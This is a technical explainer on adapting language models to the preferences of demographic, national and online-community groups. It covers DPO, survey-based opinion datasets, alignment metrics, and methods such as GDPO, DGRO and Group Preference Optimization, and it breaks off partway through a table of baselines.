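# Adapting language models to the preferences of user groups with few-shot and active learning methods

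## Preference data, groups and the cost of feedback

In preference training, developers adjust a language model's answers to what people like, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. People pick the better of two answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with much of ChatGPT's early success and treats it as one part of today's training, alongside imitation of good answers and practice on tasks that a program can mark.

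Preference training treats "what people like" as the same for everyone, but people disagree about many subjects, including religion, politics and how blunt an answer should be. Adapting a model to a group means changing its answers to suit a set of people whose preferences a developer models together, such as a country, a demographic category or an online community. The direct way is to collect a full set of preferences from each group and train a separate model on it, but the cost grows with every group added. To reduce this cost, few-shot methods aim to work with a handful of preferences per group, while active learning methods choose which preferences to pay for.

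### Comparisons, reward models and policies

The basic unit of preference data is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two candidate responses, and a person's choice between them. Much of the method's appeal is that picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one. The choice is only relative, so both responses may be wrong, with the preferred one just less wrong than the other.

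To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one comes from a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score r, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. Only the gap counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The formula also runs backwards: if A wins a fraction P of the time, the gap is ln(P/(1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds.

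A reward model predicts these scores for responses that nobody has compared. Developers usually take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, the score r, and train it on comparisons with the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is about 0.1 when the chosen response scores 2.2 higher than the rejected one. It rises to about 2.3 when the chosen response scores 2.2 lower, and training then pushes the scores toward the opposite order.

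The policy is the language model that writes the answers. In the older of the two usual training methods, the reward model scores the policy's answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, a frozen copy of its starting point. Without that penalty, the policy can drift towards text that the reward model scores unreliably, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

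Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r expresses the reward through the policy itself, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so the extra term cancels. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives, for a prompt x with chosen response A and rejected response B,

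loss = −log σ( β log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)] )

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the frozen reference. The first logarithm measures how much more probable training has made the chosen response, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Their difference, scaled by β, acts as the reward gap. The logistic function turns that gap into a predicted probability of the person's choice, and −log penalises a low probability. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, because a smaller shift in probability then produces the same reward gap.

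Each training step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate when they removed this weighting. In their tests of sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. DPO is also much simpler to run, and many of the group methods build on it.

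Two other common tools are low-rank adapters (LoRA) and text embeddings. A low-rank adapter leaves a model's original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter trains about 65,500. Adapters are therefore small enough to store one per group, but each still needs labels to learn from. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a passage, and passages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. A small model can then work on these lists instead of the full text.

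### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose 60% of raters belong to a group whose members choose response X over response Y with probability 0.9. The other 40% belong to a group whose members choose X with probability 0.2. A pooled model trains on everyone's comparisons with no record of who made them. In its data, X wins with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the fitted reward gap is ln(0.62/0.38), about 0.49.

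The gap is ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, for the majority and ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.39, for the minority. A gap of 0.49 would describe raters who mildly prefer X, but the data includes no such raters. More comparisons from the same mix of raters would only make the estimate of 0.62 more precise.

Training a policy on the pooled reward amplifies the mild average preference for X and makes things worse for the minority. If the reference policy writes X and Y equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of X by exp(0.49/0.1), roughly 130, and so writes X more than 99% of the time. People who would pick Y four times out of five almost never see it. Which group is worse off depends on the mix of raters recruited. If the first group made up less than three sevenths of the raters, about 43%, the pooled gap would change sign and the policy would write mostly Y.

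An obvious fix is to let the reward depend on the group as well as on the prompt and response. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* by attaching a description of the group to the prompt. They also point out that a shared model can still fit some groups badly, because those groups supply less data or have preferences that are harder to learn. The model can't learn a group's preferences from its label alone, so it still needs feedback from the group's members.

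### Groups of people and groups of responses

The names of methods in this field are easy to confuse. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) train a small add-on model to predict a new group's preferences from a few examples. Group robust preference optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues, changes DPO so that training puts more weight on the groups with the worst losses. In both names, "group" refers to a group of people.

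*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that uses less memory. Its "group" is a set of responses that the policy generates for one prompt, not a group of users. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers to a mathematics problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. PPO normally needs a second network, typically as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how GRPO estimates the baseline from the group's scores instead.

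The abbreviation GRPO causes the most confusion. Ramesh and colleagues use it for their method, but nearly everyone else uses it for DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization, which solves an unrelated problem. A policy trained with DeepSeek's algorithm on the pooled reward model above will favour X, just as it would with any other optimiser.

### Datasets that keep track of who answered

Studying groups requires data that link each judgement to a person's background, and most preference datasets lack that link. Three exceptions recur throughout the research, two of which come from opinion polls.

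In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions and answers from respondents grouped into 60 US demographic groups by attributes such as party, income, religion and age. To test a model, the researchers asked it the same questions, recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, and compared that distribution with each group's on a scale from 0 to 1.

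The nine models they tested, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, are now outdated, but the results shaped later research. All 60 groups resembled the US population as a whole more closely than any model did. Models that had only learned to predict text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback came closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of the tuned models, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for the very conservative. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, even though real groups are divided. All nine models matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over and widowed people poorly. Naming the target group in the prompt usually improved the match slightly but removed none of the disparities.

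*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models on a subset of OpinionQA. Overall agreement with people depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups by how well the models matched them was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The best-matched groups were Southerners and people with less formal education, nearly the reverse of what the 2023 study found for OpenAI's tuned policies. The difference may come from testing reward models rather than policies. Most of the seven reward models also date from 2023. As in the earlier study, prompting did not correct the skew.

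In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested four open policy models of 3 to 8 billion parameters against 13 OpinionQA groups. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the unadapted models picked a given group's most common answer 29% of the time.

GlobalOpinionQA extends the approach of OpinionQA, which covers Americans, to other countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, combined 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey, and averaged the answers within each country. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. In Russia, 83% of respondents chose the economy, compared with 49% in Turkey and 41% in the United States. The Anthropic model they tested gave the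 economy a probability of 1.35%.

When asked to answer as a Russian would, that model gave a caricature of Russian opinion. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it assigned 74% probability to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of actual Russians chose, and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42% chose. Averaging by country also hides the disagreement within each country, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge.

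Two years later, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that models still match opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile better than in Myanmar or Egypt. Asking the questions in the local language improved the match in over 82% of the 240 cases tested, whereas Durmus and colleagues found no such benefit from translating into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

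PRISM is closer to how people use chatbots. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models responded to each opening prompt, and the participant rated each response using a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. Researchers can turn these ratings into comparisons between responses. The participants all wrote in English and skewed white, Western and educated.

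PRISM also shows that people disagree even when the subject is the same. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked near-identical questions about whether God exists, and they still differed over which responses they liked. Kirk and colleagues then simulated small panels, each of which chose one model for everybody. Compared with a representative panel of 100, a panel of 100 white Americans appeared to raise average satisfaction across the US sample but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model would have been the favourite of only 45% of US participants when shown beside three others.

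A poll gives the share of a group that chose each answer option. Zhao, Dang and Grover treat each option as a response and that share as its preference score, which is cheap and leaves little doubt about the correct prediction. However, Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a model that matches a group on multiple-choice questions also matches it in free-form answers, and much of the evidence on group adaptation is subject to the same doubt.

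### What feedback costs, and which feedback to buy

Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for commercial preference data costs about $500,000. The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and much of the early material is likely to be discarded. The data work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer can't simply reuse the same labels for every later model. At $500,000 each, separate contracts for the 22 US groups in Zhao, Dang and Grover's experiments would cost about $11 million.

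Academic collection is cheaper. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average. That works out at £10.50 each, nearly £16,000 in total and about £2 per conversation. These figures exclude platform fees, the cost of running 21 models, and the researchers' time.

Feedback from another language model costs far less than human feedback, and Lambert reports that it performs about as well in academic comparisons. It is riskier for group adaptation because the model giving the feedback may share the errors the developer is trying to correct, such as mistakes about what Russians prefer.

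Much of the feedback that developers could collect would also not help them learn how groups differ. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* started with 1,065 training questions and dropped those that had too few respondents or had the same most common answer in every group being compared. This left 939 questions for comparing Democrats and Republicans, but only 450 for comparing men and women. A developer who chose questions at random to study how men and women differ would therefore have spent more than half the money on questions the filter removed.

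Those researchers already had the survey answers when they filtered. A developer working with a new group doesn't, and has to guess which questions will be informative. Active learning methods make that guess by using what the learner has learned so far to choose which labels to collect next, instead of drawing them at random. The learner ranks the candidates with a formula called the acquisition rule, collects some answers, updates its predictions and ranks again. The query budget is the number of human labels or answers that the developer can pay for. Random selection under the same budget is the baseline to beat. It is hard to dismiss because it requires almost no computation and doesn't depend on the learner's estimates of which labels would be informative, which may be wrong.

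A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to decide how to adapt a shared model to a group and what data to collect. The adaptation method uses a few of the group's known preferences to predict its preferences on all other prompts. Collecting data involves choosing which comparisons and questions to use, and which people to ask. These decisions are linked because the amount and kind of data needed depend on the method. An adapter that learns a group's preferences from scratch needs labels spread across everything the group might ask about. A model already trained on many other groups can use fewer labels, provided they distinguish the new group from those it has seen.

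## Choosing the groups and what the model should match

Before choosing an adaptation method or paying for labels, a developer has to decide which people form one group and what it means for the model to match them. Both decisions affect what data to collect. For example, a dataset that holds only a country's average answers can't show how women there differ from men, or what any one person prefers.

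### Four ways to define a group

Zhao and colleagues use "group" to mean any collection of people, or even a single person. In practice, researchers usually define a group as a demographic category, a country, an online community, or a cluster that an algorithm finds in people's preferences.

Demographic categories are convenient because polls already record them, but combining them soon leaves too little data for each group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used 43,402 ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text is. The data included each rater's gender, age bracket, race and education, which give 144 possible combinations, but the average text had only about six ratings. The study therefore removed categories with too few raters and combined at most two attributes.

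The results no longer include people in the removed categories. People also have to reveal sensitive facts, such as their income or religion, to answer demographic questions. And the categories only roughly predict what someone prefers. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier work in which a rater's past ratings were a better predictor.

Grouping by country takes only one fact about each person, and national surveys supply thousands of respondents. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. They scored how close each person's answers were to each model's, then tested how well the person's background predicted that closeness. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variance, depending on the model, which was at least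 as much as 15 socio-demographic variables explained together. Country and socio-demographics combined explained 28% to 43%, so neither can replace the other as a predictor.

These figures measure people's distance from a model, not from each other, and two people can be equally far from a model in opposite directions. The result also depends on the questions, since country explained much less for six of the ten models on a subset of 21 questions about basic personal values. Muslim respondents had the lowest average match of any socio-demographic group in the study, and a model adapted to the average Swede or Bulgarian could easily match them poorly.

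Online communities are useful groups to choose because their members chose to join, and their posts and votes already exist, so nobody has to fill in a questionnaire. But even if the posts are public, members wrote them for each other, not to train a model. Gerard and Volkova (2026, *Density-Guided Response Optimization*) point out that such data leave out people who read without posting and people who have left, although a model adapted to the community affects them too.

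An algorithm can also look for groups in the preferences themselves. *A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods from 2024. EM-DPO learns several types of preference and a way of responding to each, and Minmax-DPO builds on it to protect the types that a shared model would serve worst. The paper criticises both for needing heavy computation and for depending on how the subgroups are defined.

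Clustering needs no demographic questions, but it needs several choices from each person, because a single comparison is weak evidence of someone's type. Those linked choices are personal data too. People with rare tastes may end up in the nearest large cluster. A cluster also has no name, so a developer can find more members only by asking candidates to make the same comparisons.

If people consent, the most flexible choice is to store each person's answers under a random identifier, together with their country and any attributes they are willing to share. The developer can regroup the data later, but has more personal information to protect.

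### Three targets for a divided group

Suppose 55% of a group prefer answer X and 45% prefer answer Y. A model that matches the most common answer, the mode, always gives X. This satisfies 55% of members, the most possible without knowing who is asking.

If 55% of a group prefers answer X and 45% prefers Y, a model that matches the group's whole distribution gives X 55% of the time and Y 45% of the time. If it doesn't know who is asking, it satisfies 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5% of members on average. That is slightly worse for users than always answering X, which satisfies 55%, but its answers show how the group is split, which matters for using the model to estimate a poll result.

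A model that aims for each member's own preference can satisfy everyone, but it needs information about every member.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines the usual terms for these aims. A steerable model reflects a chosen perspective, and a distributional model matches the spread of answers in a population. The paper also describes "Overton pluralism", in which the model presents all the reasonable answers. Many users might prefer this on a question such as whether God exists, but the measures below do not reward it.

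Researchers often mix these aims. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists Group Preference Optimization, the method by Zhao and colleagues, as steerable, but lists the datasets they tested it on, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, as benchmarks for distributional alignment.

### Measuring the match

The usual measure for a distributional target is the alignment score. It measures how similar the model's predicted shares are to the group's real shares on each question, then averages this over all questions. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

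When the answers have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount" and "not much", Zhao and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. This is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it has to move. With N answer options, predicted shares p and real shares q,

W = Σ |(p₁ + … + pₖ) − (q₁ + … + qₖ)|, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

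similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

The largest possible distance is N − 1, when one distribution has all its probability on the first option and the other has all its probability on the last.

If the predicted shares are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the group's real shares are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the running totals after the first two options are 0.5 and 0.8 for the prediction and 0.4 and 0.8 for the group. They differ by 0.1 and 0, so the distance W is 0.1. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 2, gives 0.05, and the score is 0.95. If the prediction had been (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the misplaced 0.1 would have been two options away from its correct place instead of one, and the score would have been 0.90.

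Many GlobalOpinionQA questions have answers with no natural order, so counting steps between them makes no sense. For these, Zhao and colleagues subtract the Jensen-Shannon distance from 1. This distance is the square root of the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of p and q from their midpoint. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. The first pair of distributions above has a distance of about 0.10 and so scores about 0.90 instead of 0.95, which means that scores from the two versions are not comparable.

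Mode match is the share of questions on which the model's preferred answer is also the group's most common answer. For individuals, Zhao and colleagues use accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's top prediction is the option that the person chose. For the group split 55 to 45, the measures rank the same models very differently:

| What the model does | Matches the mode? | Alignment score | Members who get their preferred answer |
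|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives X | Yes | 0.55 | 55% |
| Gives X 55% of the time | Yes | 1.00 | 50.5% |
| Tosses a coin | Tie | 0.95 | 50% |
| Gives X 45% of the time | No | 0.90 | 49.5% |
| Gives each member their own preference | Yes | 1.00 | 100% |

A coin toss scores 0.95 without using any information about the group. It would score only 0.60 against a group split 90 to 10. A model that spreads its answers evenly will therefore seem to represent divided groups better than united ones.

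*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports this pattern in real data, with most models' alignment scores rising the more evenly a group's answers were spread. Among the marital-status and age groups, widowed people and people aged 65 and over gave the least evenly spread answers. These are also groups that the models tested by Santurkar and colleagues matched poorly. A low score may therefore reflect agreement within the group more than a model's bias against it, and any such comparison should include a uniform guess as a baseline.

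Mode match avoids this problem, and Occhipinti and colleagues used it to check their distributional results. But it treats a narrow majority the same as a large one and needs a rule for ties, such as the two real shares of 0.4 in the worked example. It is also unreliable in small samples. If a developer polls 25 members of the 55 to 45 group, Y will come out ahead about three times in ten. With 101 members, that still happens about one time in six.

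Two groups can have the same average rating even when their members' ratings are spread differently. In one example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated how offensive a comment was on a five-point scale. Both groups had the same average, but the men all chose one of two neighbouring points, while two women chose the lowest rating and one chose the highest. The similarity between the two groups is only 0.75 by the Wasserstein formula.

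The choice of measure can also change which model ranks higher. On one dataset in *AlignSurvey* (2025), GPT-4o was more accurate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (46.6% against 42.1%), but Claude's answers were closer to the real distribution, with a Wasserstein distance of 1.78 against 2.13. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that using a single measure for every purpose may do more harm than good. It makes more sense to choose the target based on the intended use. A support bot that posts one reply for everyone to read should match the mode, a simulated poll should match the distribution, and a personal assistant should match the individual's preference.

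### Training for the whole distribution

Ordinary preference training is poorly suited to a distributional target. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tracked the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses during DPO training on groups with conflicting preferences. The gap grew for majority views, but for minority views it started negative and became more negative.

Their alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), separates what a person believes from how they express it. A belief here is how far someone agrees with a position, such as "very good job" or "very bad job" on a question about a government's performance. The model first predicts a belief b for the prompt x and then writes a response y that fits it:

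π(y|x) = Σ π(b|x) × π(y|x, b), summed over all beliefs b

Training starts from a model that has already learned to imitate sample responses and combines two losses. The calibration loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's belief probabilities and the group's real shares, plus a term that trains the model to write the belief in words. Developers can count the shares in survey data or set other values by hand, for example to give a small minority more weight.

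The belief-conditioned preference loss is the DPO loss with a belief b added to the prompt, where b is the belief that the chosen response A expresses. So π(A|x) becomes π(A|x, b), and the other probabilities change in the same way.

In the 55 to 45 group, ordinary DPO trains on contradictory comparisons for the same prompt. GDPO removes the conflict by learning that X beats Y given a belief in X, and that Y beats X given a belief in Y. The calibration loss sets how often the model uses each belief.

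Yao and colleagues tested this on questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 rewrote the questions as small talk and wrote a reply for each answer option. The researchers then built comparisons in which each reply was chosen in proportion to the share of the country's respondents who gave that answer. The results below are for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They show the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the country's real distribution of answers, so lower is better.

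| Method | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.499 |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with examples | 0.134 | 0.140 | 0.211 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen replies | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

GDPO came closest to the target proportions in every country, but plain fine-tuning on the chosen replies was second and far ahead of DPO. Someone who only needs the right proportions can get much of the benefit from that simpler method. When each loss was used alone, the calibration loss produced most of the improvement in matching the proportions, and the preference loss did not help.

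GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt had distances of 0.53 to 0.55, worse than any of the trained models. This was a weak test because each example showed one sampled opinion rather than the share of the group that held each opinion.

The results for written replies were weaker than those for proportions. An automated judge found that only 57% to 59% of GDPO's replies expressed the belief the model had just stated, compared with 39% to 47% for DPO. In a second test, on Amazon reviews of 692 films, the star rating served as the belief, and GDPO again beat DPO and fine-tuning on both proportions and consistency.

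GDPO adds little computing time, about 16% per training pass in one measurement, but it needs a separate model for each group. It is not a few-shot method, since the larger US training set had 176,905 examples. It also needs data in which people's beliefs are explicit, which most preference datasets lack. As a possible solution, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o infer the beliefs behind 300 comparisons from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4 condensed them into 23 statements. They did not train a model on the result. Wang and colleagues also object that GDPO depends heavily on dividing people's beliefs correctly.

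### Learning from what a community accepts

Some communities have no survey shares or labelled comparisons, and asking for them could do harm, for example in a support forum for people with eating disorders. Density-Guided Response Optimization (DGRO), by Gerard and Volkova, infers preferences from the posts a community has already accepted by replying to them, voting for them or leaving them up.

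DGRO works in three steps:

1. It computes a text embedding for each post and for the conversation that the post answered. For a new conversation, it finds the most similar past conversations, 150 in the main tests, and collects the replies that the community accepted there.
2. It scores each candidate response by its average closeness to those replies, using a function that falls off quickly with distance. A high score, or density, means that the candidate resembles what members usually accept in that situation.
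3. It treats the higher-scoring candidate in each pair as the preferred one and trains the policy on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

To check whether density tracks preference, Gerard and Volkova used seven Reddit communities where votes showed which of two replies members liked better. Members preferred the denser reply in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the community. A reward model trained on human preferences picked the preferred reply in 65% to 80%. Density measured across a whole community, rather than among similar conversations, matched their preference in only 49% to 68%. The method worked better where members agreed more strongly.

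That check shows that typical replies tend to win votes, but not that the method can tell accepted posts from rejected ones, because the pool of reference posts included both the preferred and the less preferred replies.

The main test covered eating-disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and Russian-language communities on the social network VK that document conflicts. Three language models judged which responses were more relevant and authentic. DGRO's responses won 72% to 81% of comparisons with an unadapted model and 60% to 66% with a model that had community examples in its prompt. They won only 54% to 58% against plain fine-tuning on the community's posts, and on Reddit the margin of error for that comparison extended almost down to 50%.

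On a sample of 200 cases, the judges agreed with the majority of three human experts 78% of the time. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, and they were specialists in the subject, so the results don't show what the members themselves would choose.

DGRO also favours the mode of a community's replies. If a community is split into camps of 55% and 45% with equally varied replies, the larger camp's replies will usually be denser. DGRO will then label them as preferred nearly every time, and the 45% will almost vanish from the training data.

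The same mechanism copies harmful norms, which is a serious risk in an eating-disorder forum. People can also manipulate it by coordinating their votes. It fails when no candidate resembles anything the community has accepted. In one conversation about the safety of a weight-loss drug, it ranked an irrelevant definition of the keto diet above a question about the drug's supply.

Gerard and Volkova advise against using DGRO across a whole platform. They regard it as a tool for analysis that isn't ready to deploy without community consent and oversight. They also conclude that small, divided or fast-changing communities still need explicit human feedback. A developer working with such a community has to ask its members what they prefer, and will usually have only a few answers to learn from.

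## Group Preference Optimization step by step

Group Preference Optimization (GPO) first learns from many other groups to compensate for having few answers from a new group. Zhao and colleagues released the method in October 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Several later methods build on it or use it as a baseline.

GPO leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds a small, separate transformer, the preference module. A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's language models. It takes a list of tokens, each a vector of numbers, and repeatedly updates each token with information from the others, a step called attention. Tokens in a language model stand for words or pieces of words, while each token in GPO's module stands for a whole answer to a question, together with how popular that answer is in the group.

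### Turning a poll into training data

A survey question with four answer options gives four training points. For each option, the base language model processes the question and the option together and produces a vector for every token. GPO averages these vectors into one embedding, x. For Alpaca-7B, one of the two base models in the original experiments, x is a list of 4,096 numbers. The preference score y is the share of the group that chose the option, so the four scores add up to 1.

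The embeddings don't depend on the group, so a developer can compute them once and reuse them for every group, changing only the scores. They also keep the input short, because a 50-word question and answer takes up one token instead of 50 or more.

Zhao and colleagues also tried using only the vector of the last piece of text, which gave an alignment score of 0.903 on the US survey, compared with 0.946 for the average. Joining the last vector to the average gave 0.942, which did not improve on the average alone.

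### Learning from many groups

Meta-training repeats these steps until the module stops improving:

1. Pick one of the training groups at random.
2. Pick the number of context examples, m, at random. In the experiments, m lay between 10 and 100.
3. Split the group's data at random into m context points and a remainder of target points, keeping all the options of a question on the same side.
4. Give the module the embeddings and scores of the context points, but only the embeddings of the target points, and have it predict the missing scores.
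5. Adjust the module's weights to make the real scores more probable.

Each round mimics the situation of a developer who has some of a new group's answers and needs the rest. Varying m prepares the module for different numbers of examples. Keeping a question's options together stops the module from seeing three of the four shares in the context and finding the fourth by subtraction, which would teach it nothing about the group.

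Write C for the context, the pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ). Training then maximises

L(θ) = E[ log p(yₘ₊₁, …, yₙ | xₘ₊₁, …, xₙ, C) ]

where θ stands for the module's weights and E for the average over random groups and splits. The formula asks for one joint prediction of all the target scores. GPO simplifies it by assuming conditional independence: once the context is known, one target's score carries no further information about another's. The joint probability then becomes a product, and its logarithm a sum:

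L(θ) = E[ Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, C) ], summed over i = m + 1 to n

With this assumption, the module can predict any number of targets in one pass, regardless of their order. The assumption isn't strictly true, since the shares for one question have to add up to 1. GPO restores that constraint at the end with a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.

The architecture comes from *Transformer Neural Processes* (Nguyen and Grover, 2022). Nguyen and Grover warned that assuming the targets are independent can be too strong. On synthetic curves, a version that predicted the targets one after another did better, with a log-likelihood of 1.63 against 1.39 on one type of curve. Zhao and colleagues also tried modelling the dependencies, but found no noticeable improvement on preferences and kept the simpler version.

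### Changes to the standard transformer

GPO's transformer leaves out positional encodings, which language models usually add to each token to mark its place in the sequence, since word order matters in text. A set of poll results has no order, so shuffling the examples shouldn't change the prediction.

GPO joins each embedding x and its score y into a single token, because separate tokens would not show which score belongs to which answer. A target has no known score, so a 0 takes the place of y.

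The last change is to the attention mask, which sets which tokens can draw information from which others. Context tokens draw on each other. Target tokens draw on the context but not on other targets, as the independence assumption requires. The prediction for a climate question is therefore the same whether the developer asks about it alone or with a hundred others. The mask also keeps the module from treating the 0 in a target token as a real share of 0%, because no other token draws on that target token.

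To test these changes, Zhao and colleagues compared the module with a standard transformer that had positional encodings and made its predictions in sequence. With 40%, 60% and 80% of the groups in meta-training, GPO scored 0.798, 0.820 and 0.799, while the standard transformer scored 0.780, 0.782 and 0.772. The changes therefore improved scores by only 0.02 to 0.04.

### A held-out group with 15 examples

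Suppose a developer has meta-trained the module on other US groups and now wants to predict how American Hindus would answer a question about climate change. The developer has Hindu respondents' answers to 15 other survey questions. Every question has four options. The output figures in this example are invented.

1. The base model embeds the 60 combinations of question and option, and the developer attaches the share of Hindus who chose each one. This gives 60 context tokens.
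2. The base model embeds the climate question with each of its four options. These become four target tokens, with 0 in place of the score.
3. All 64 tokens go through the module once. Each target draws on the 60 context tokens, and attention can give more weight to a question about environmental rules than to one about gun laws. Meta-training has already fitted how answers to such questions tend to go together across groups.
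4. The module outputs four raw numbers, say 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.0. The softmax turns them into predicted shares of 51%, 31%, 11% and 7%.

No weights change at any point. To switch to another group, the developer replaces the 60 context tokens with that group's.

Zhao and colleagues report a real case in which GPO, given 15 examples, raised the predicted share of Hindus choosing the first option on a climate question, in line with the survey data. Llama2-13B, prompted with the group to imitate, gave one option too large a share. College graduates' views were more evenly split, and GPO's predictions preserved that balance.

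The method is few-shot only in the number of questions it uses. Each of these 15 examples pairs a question with the share of the group that chose each answer, so it contains far more information than a single label, and someone has to poll people to get it. A developer who asks 100 members all 15 questions collects 1,500 answers, and each share could still be off by up to about 10 percentage points.

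Zhao and colleagues tried attaching an embedded description of the group to every token, which could have reduced the number of examples needed, but scores fell by 0.01 to 0.02. They suggest that the module, unlike a language model, has no general knowledge of what Hindus or Republicans tend to think. It also had at most about 18 groups to learn from, which is very few for learning what a description implies.

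### From predicted scores to different answers

The module outputs a set of scores and does not change how the language model writes. A developer has to use these scores to change what users see.

The simplest way to use the preference module is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n candidate responses, the module scores them for the group, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This needs no further training, but the model has to generate n responses for every reply.

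The alternative is to use the module as the reward model in PPO. The policy then directly writes in the preferred way, but it serves only the group whose scores were used to train it, so supporting several groups again takes much of the work of training separate models.

Zhao and colleagues also explain how to adapt the module to comparisons. Each context example would contain two responses, and the module would predict which one the group prefers. With eight candidates for a new prompt, it would judge all 28 pairs, and the user would receive the candidate with the most wins.

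The GPO experiments don't test any of these steps. They compare the module's predicted shares with the real survey shares, so they measure how well GPO predicts a group's answers but not how well a language model writes for that group.

### The original experiments

The US experiment used 22 demographic groups and 500 OpinionQA questions on which groups often disagree. The international experiment used 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA, including Nigeria, Egypt, Japan, Brazil and New Zealand. The base models were Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions, and Llama2-13B-chat, which Meta tuned on more than a million human preferences.

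Zhao and colleagues meta-trained the module on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest, repeating each run with three random seeds. A new group supplied 15 context examples with Alpaca and 20 with Llama2. They compared GPO with seven baselines:

| Baseline | How it predicts a group's answers | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | Gives every option the same share | About level with unprompted Alpaca on the US survey |
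| Unprompted model | Uses the base model's own probabilities | Llama2 scored below a uniform guess on both surveys |
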